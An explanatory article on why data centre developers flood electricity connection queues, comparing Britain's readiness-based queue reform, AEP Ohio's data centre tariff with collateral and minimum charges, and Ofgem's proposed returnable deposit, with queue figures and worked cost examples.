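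### Why a place in Britain's power queue attracts requests

AI companies also compete for electricity. A data centre needs a grid connection, and in many places its developer has to queue for one. According to *Curate* (2026), a consultation by Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, joining the British queue has traditionally cost little more than the studies and paperwork for the application. The developer can then choose whether to build.

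Land is worth much more once it has planning permission and a grid connection, so a place in the connection queue is valuable even to someone who never intends to run a data centre. Some firms specialise in obtaining the land, permission and connection and selling them together to a builder. A firm with several such sites may need to sell only one to make a good return.

Between November 2024 and June 2025, the electricity requested by prospective consumers in the British queue rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts (GW). Great Britain's peak demand was about 45 GW. By Ofgem's count, about 73 GW of the queue came from some 315 data centre projects, which would cost around £693 billion to build, or 23% of the UK's annual output. Campbell (2026), in *Data centre electricity requests reach 150% of UK peak demand, regulator finds*, reports a newer Ofgem count of 75.8 GW across 373 projects.

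Ofgem concludes, mainly from the size of the queue and the incentives to join it, that many of these projects are speculative or could never be built. It also found more direct evidence that some developers wanted a place in the queue more than the project they had described. Between May 2024 and August 2025, projects totalling at least 9 GW changed from batteries to data centres while in the queue. Some of those developers may have responded to a real change in the market, but their original requests were a poor guide to what they would build.

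Other developers hedge by applying at several sites. Suppose a company wants one data centre and applies at three sites because it expects to fail at two of them. It would build at any of the three, so none of its requests is a lie, but together they make its need look three times as large as it is, and a network planner who accepts every request as stated will plan for three data centres.

### Britain asks for proof of readiness

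Britain's queue for grid connections used to be first-come, first-served. *Connections Reform Results*, from the electricity system operator NESO, describes a new rule that gives priority to projects that are ready to build and needed. To count as ready, a project has to provide evidence about its land and planning. The UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026) explains that generation and storage projects also have to fit the national clean power plan, which limits each technology to the amount the country needs. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that all projects that consume electricity, including data centres, count as needed.

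The total queue had grown to over 700 GW. The new version that NESO published on 8 December 2025 totalled 381.5 GW, according to Walker Morris' *New connections delivery pipeline explained*. Nearly all of the reduction came from generation and storage, of which over 300 GW lost priority. Demand in the queue for the high-voltage transmission network was 97 GW in June 2025 and 99 GW in the new version.

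Requiring proof of land therefore did little to shrink the part of the queue that contains the data centres, as we might expect if many applicants are firms whose business is securing land. Some weak projects may have left, but battery projects that had become data centres may have replaced them in the total.

The larger fall in generation and storage is hard to interpret as a measure of honesty. NESO's *Connections Reform Detailed Results Data* (2026) lists four reasons why a project did not get a confirmed offer: its developer sent no declaration of readiness, its developer chose not to seek a confirmed offer, it did not fit the national plan, or it was not ready. A solar farm with land, permission and funding could lose its place because the plan had no room for more solar in that area.

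According to *Grid queue cut to 283 gigawatts, dates slip*, a company newsletter by Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), most of the capacity that lost a fixed date belonged to developers who had opted out. If so, many developers gave up a firm place once they had to support their claim with evidence. Some may have had no evidence, and others may have had a real project that wasn't ready or expected the national plan to exclude them.

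### Ohio asks for land and money

AEP Ohio, Ohio's largest electricity company, had stopped signing up new data centres in central Ohio because its network there was full. Tomich (2026) reports in *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs* that by the summer of 2025, 50 customers wanted a total of 30 GW. That was about three times New York City's peak demand. On 9 July 2025, the state regulator approved new terms for data centres and ordered the company to end its moratorium (PUCO, 2025).

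Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a customer that wants 25 megawatts (MW) or more must first own, lease or hold an option on a site, and pay between $10,000 and $100,000 for a study. It must then sign a contract for up to 12 years. Unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it must also provide a guarantee or collateral worth half the total minimum charges over that period. If it cancels before the connection is ready, it must repay what AEP Ohio spent on building the connection.

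By the first deadline, in September 2025, customers had requested studies for 36 sites totaling 13.0 GW, according to a letter AEP Ohio (2025) sent them that November. By February 2026, they had signed contracts for 5.6 GW, according to New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts ‘right-sized load’ as data center pipeline shrinks further*.

| Queue | Main new conditions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
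| Britain, all projects | Evidence of land and planning; generation and storage must fit the national plan | Over 700 GW | 381.5 GW | About −45% |
| Britain, demand on the transmission network only | Evidence of land and planning | 97 GW | 99 GW | +2% |
| AEP Ohio, first hurdle | Control of a site and a study fee | About 30 GW | 13.0 GW | −57% |
| AEP Ohio, second hurdle | Long contract, collateral and minimum charges | 13.0 GW | 5.6 GW | −57% |

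The study fee alone is unlikely to have caused the first fall. It never exceeds $1,000 per MW, whereas Ofgem puts the cost of building a data centre at about £9.5 million per MW. Customers already knew about the contract that would follow, and anyone who could not provide the collateral had little reason to pay for a study. The requirement to control a site came into force at the same time, so we cannot tell from the figures how much each condition contributed.

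The second fall has another possible cause. Before customers had to sign, the company told them that it could not connect any new projects until about the end of 2031, and that some would probably have to wait until 2033. (New Project Media later reported projected dates by 2030.) A developer with a genuine need for power in 2028 might well have withdrawn.

The regional figures suggest that delay was not the main reason. All the projects outside central Ohio had the earlier date, while over 40% of the capacity in central Ohio had the later one. Yet customers signed contracts for only 25% of the capacity they had requested outside central Ohio, compared with 49% inside it. This evidence is not conclusive, because projects in the two areas may differ in other ways.

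The new terms may have led some developers to leave the queue and get their power elsewhere, without reducing how much they need. Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), a policy brief by a think tank that opposes the new terms, puts the wait for a grid connection at four to five years. A gas turbine on the developer's own site can be running in 12 to 18 months.

Even so, the original 30 GW was much more than customers would commit to. According to Energy Central, manufacturers were arguing three days before the company reported the signed total that its reduced forecast of 13 GW was still at least 3.3 GW too high. The signed total was 7.4 GW below that forecast.

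The Ohio terms also discourage customers with real projects from requesting a larger connection than they need. After an initial build-up period, a customer with a contract for 100 MW pays for at least 82.5 MW, even if it uses only 60. The company counts affiliated firms together when it calculates this minimum, so a customer cannot lower it by dividing its request among subsidiaries.

### What a returnable deposit can reveal

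Ofgem has proposed a deposit for British data centres of 40 MW or more. A developer would put up between £237,500 and £712,500 per MW when it accepts a connection offer. It would get the deposit back once the data centre is connected, and lose it if the project fails. For a 100 MW project, the lower figure comes to about £24 million.

The deposit has a much higher expected cost for a developer that is unlikely to build. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of getting its 100 MW site built. It would lose its £24 million deposit nine times out of ten, so success has to be worth at least £214 million for the firm to break even on average. A firm with a 90% chance needs success to be worth only £2.6 million. Both figures leave out the cost of tying up the money.

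That cost would be the main one for an honest developer. Ofgem estimated it for a hypothetical project with an annual return of 14.7%. The lowest deposit would reduce the return to 14.5% if the project connected in 2029, and the highest would reduce it to 13.0% if the project had to wait until 2035. A long queue therefore makes the deposit more expensive for the developers it is meant to help.

A deposit's effect on the queue depends on its size. Spain charges about €40,000 per MW, and Ofgem understands that this has had little effect on the data centre queue there. Texas charges $50,000 per MW and Georgia charges $70,000, but these fees are too new for their effect to be judged.

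British developers pay little to apply, but they may already have had more money at stake than that. Under the existing rules, they generally have to provide security for the cost of their connection soon after accepting an offer. Ofgem examined 19 data centre projects and found that this security averaged 11.2% of construction costs, which is more than the highest deposit it has proposed. If developers across the queue faced such sums, the low cost of holding a place cannot fully explain the queue's growth. A separate reform would reduce the initial security to about 0.2%, and Ofgem designed the deposit on the assumption that this reform or a similar one would go ahead.

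Ofgem has also proposed checks that a firm with only land would find hard to pass. At set stages, a developer would have to show that it has a credible customer, has ordered electrical equipment with long delivery times, and can finance the project. Meeting these conditions would require the developer to spend money or persuade someone else to commit, though it wouldn't have to pay the operator.

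Some details of the proposal guard against false reports. Ofgem would calculate the deposit from an average construction cost, so a developer could not lower it by understating its own costs. Ofgem rejected higher rates for larger projects partly because developers might split those projects up. A director would have to sign a declaration stating whether the project is a data centre, and a false declaration discovered before connection would end the agreement.

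The deposit would be a better test of whether a developer intends to build than of how much power it needs. A developer that builds a data centre with a 100 MW connection and uses only 60 MW would still get its full deposit back. In Ohio, the minimum charge would make the same developer pay for the excess every month.
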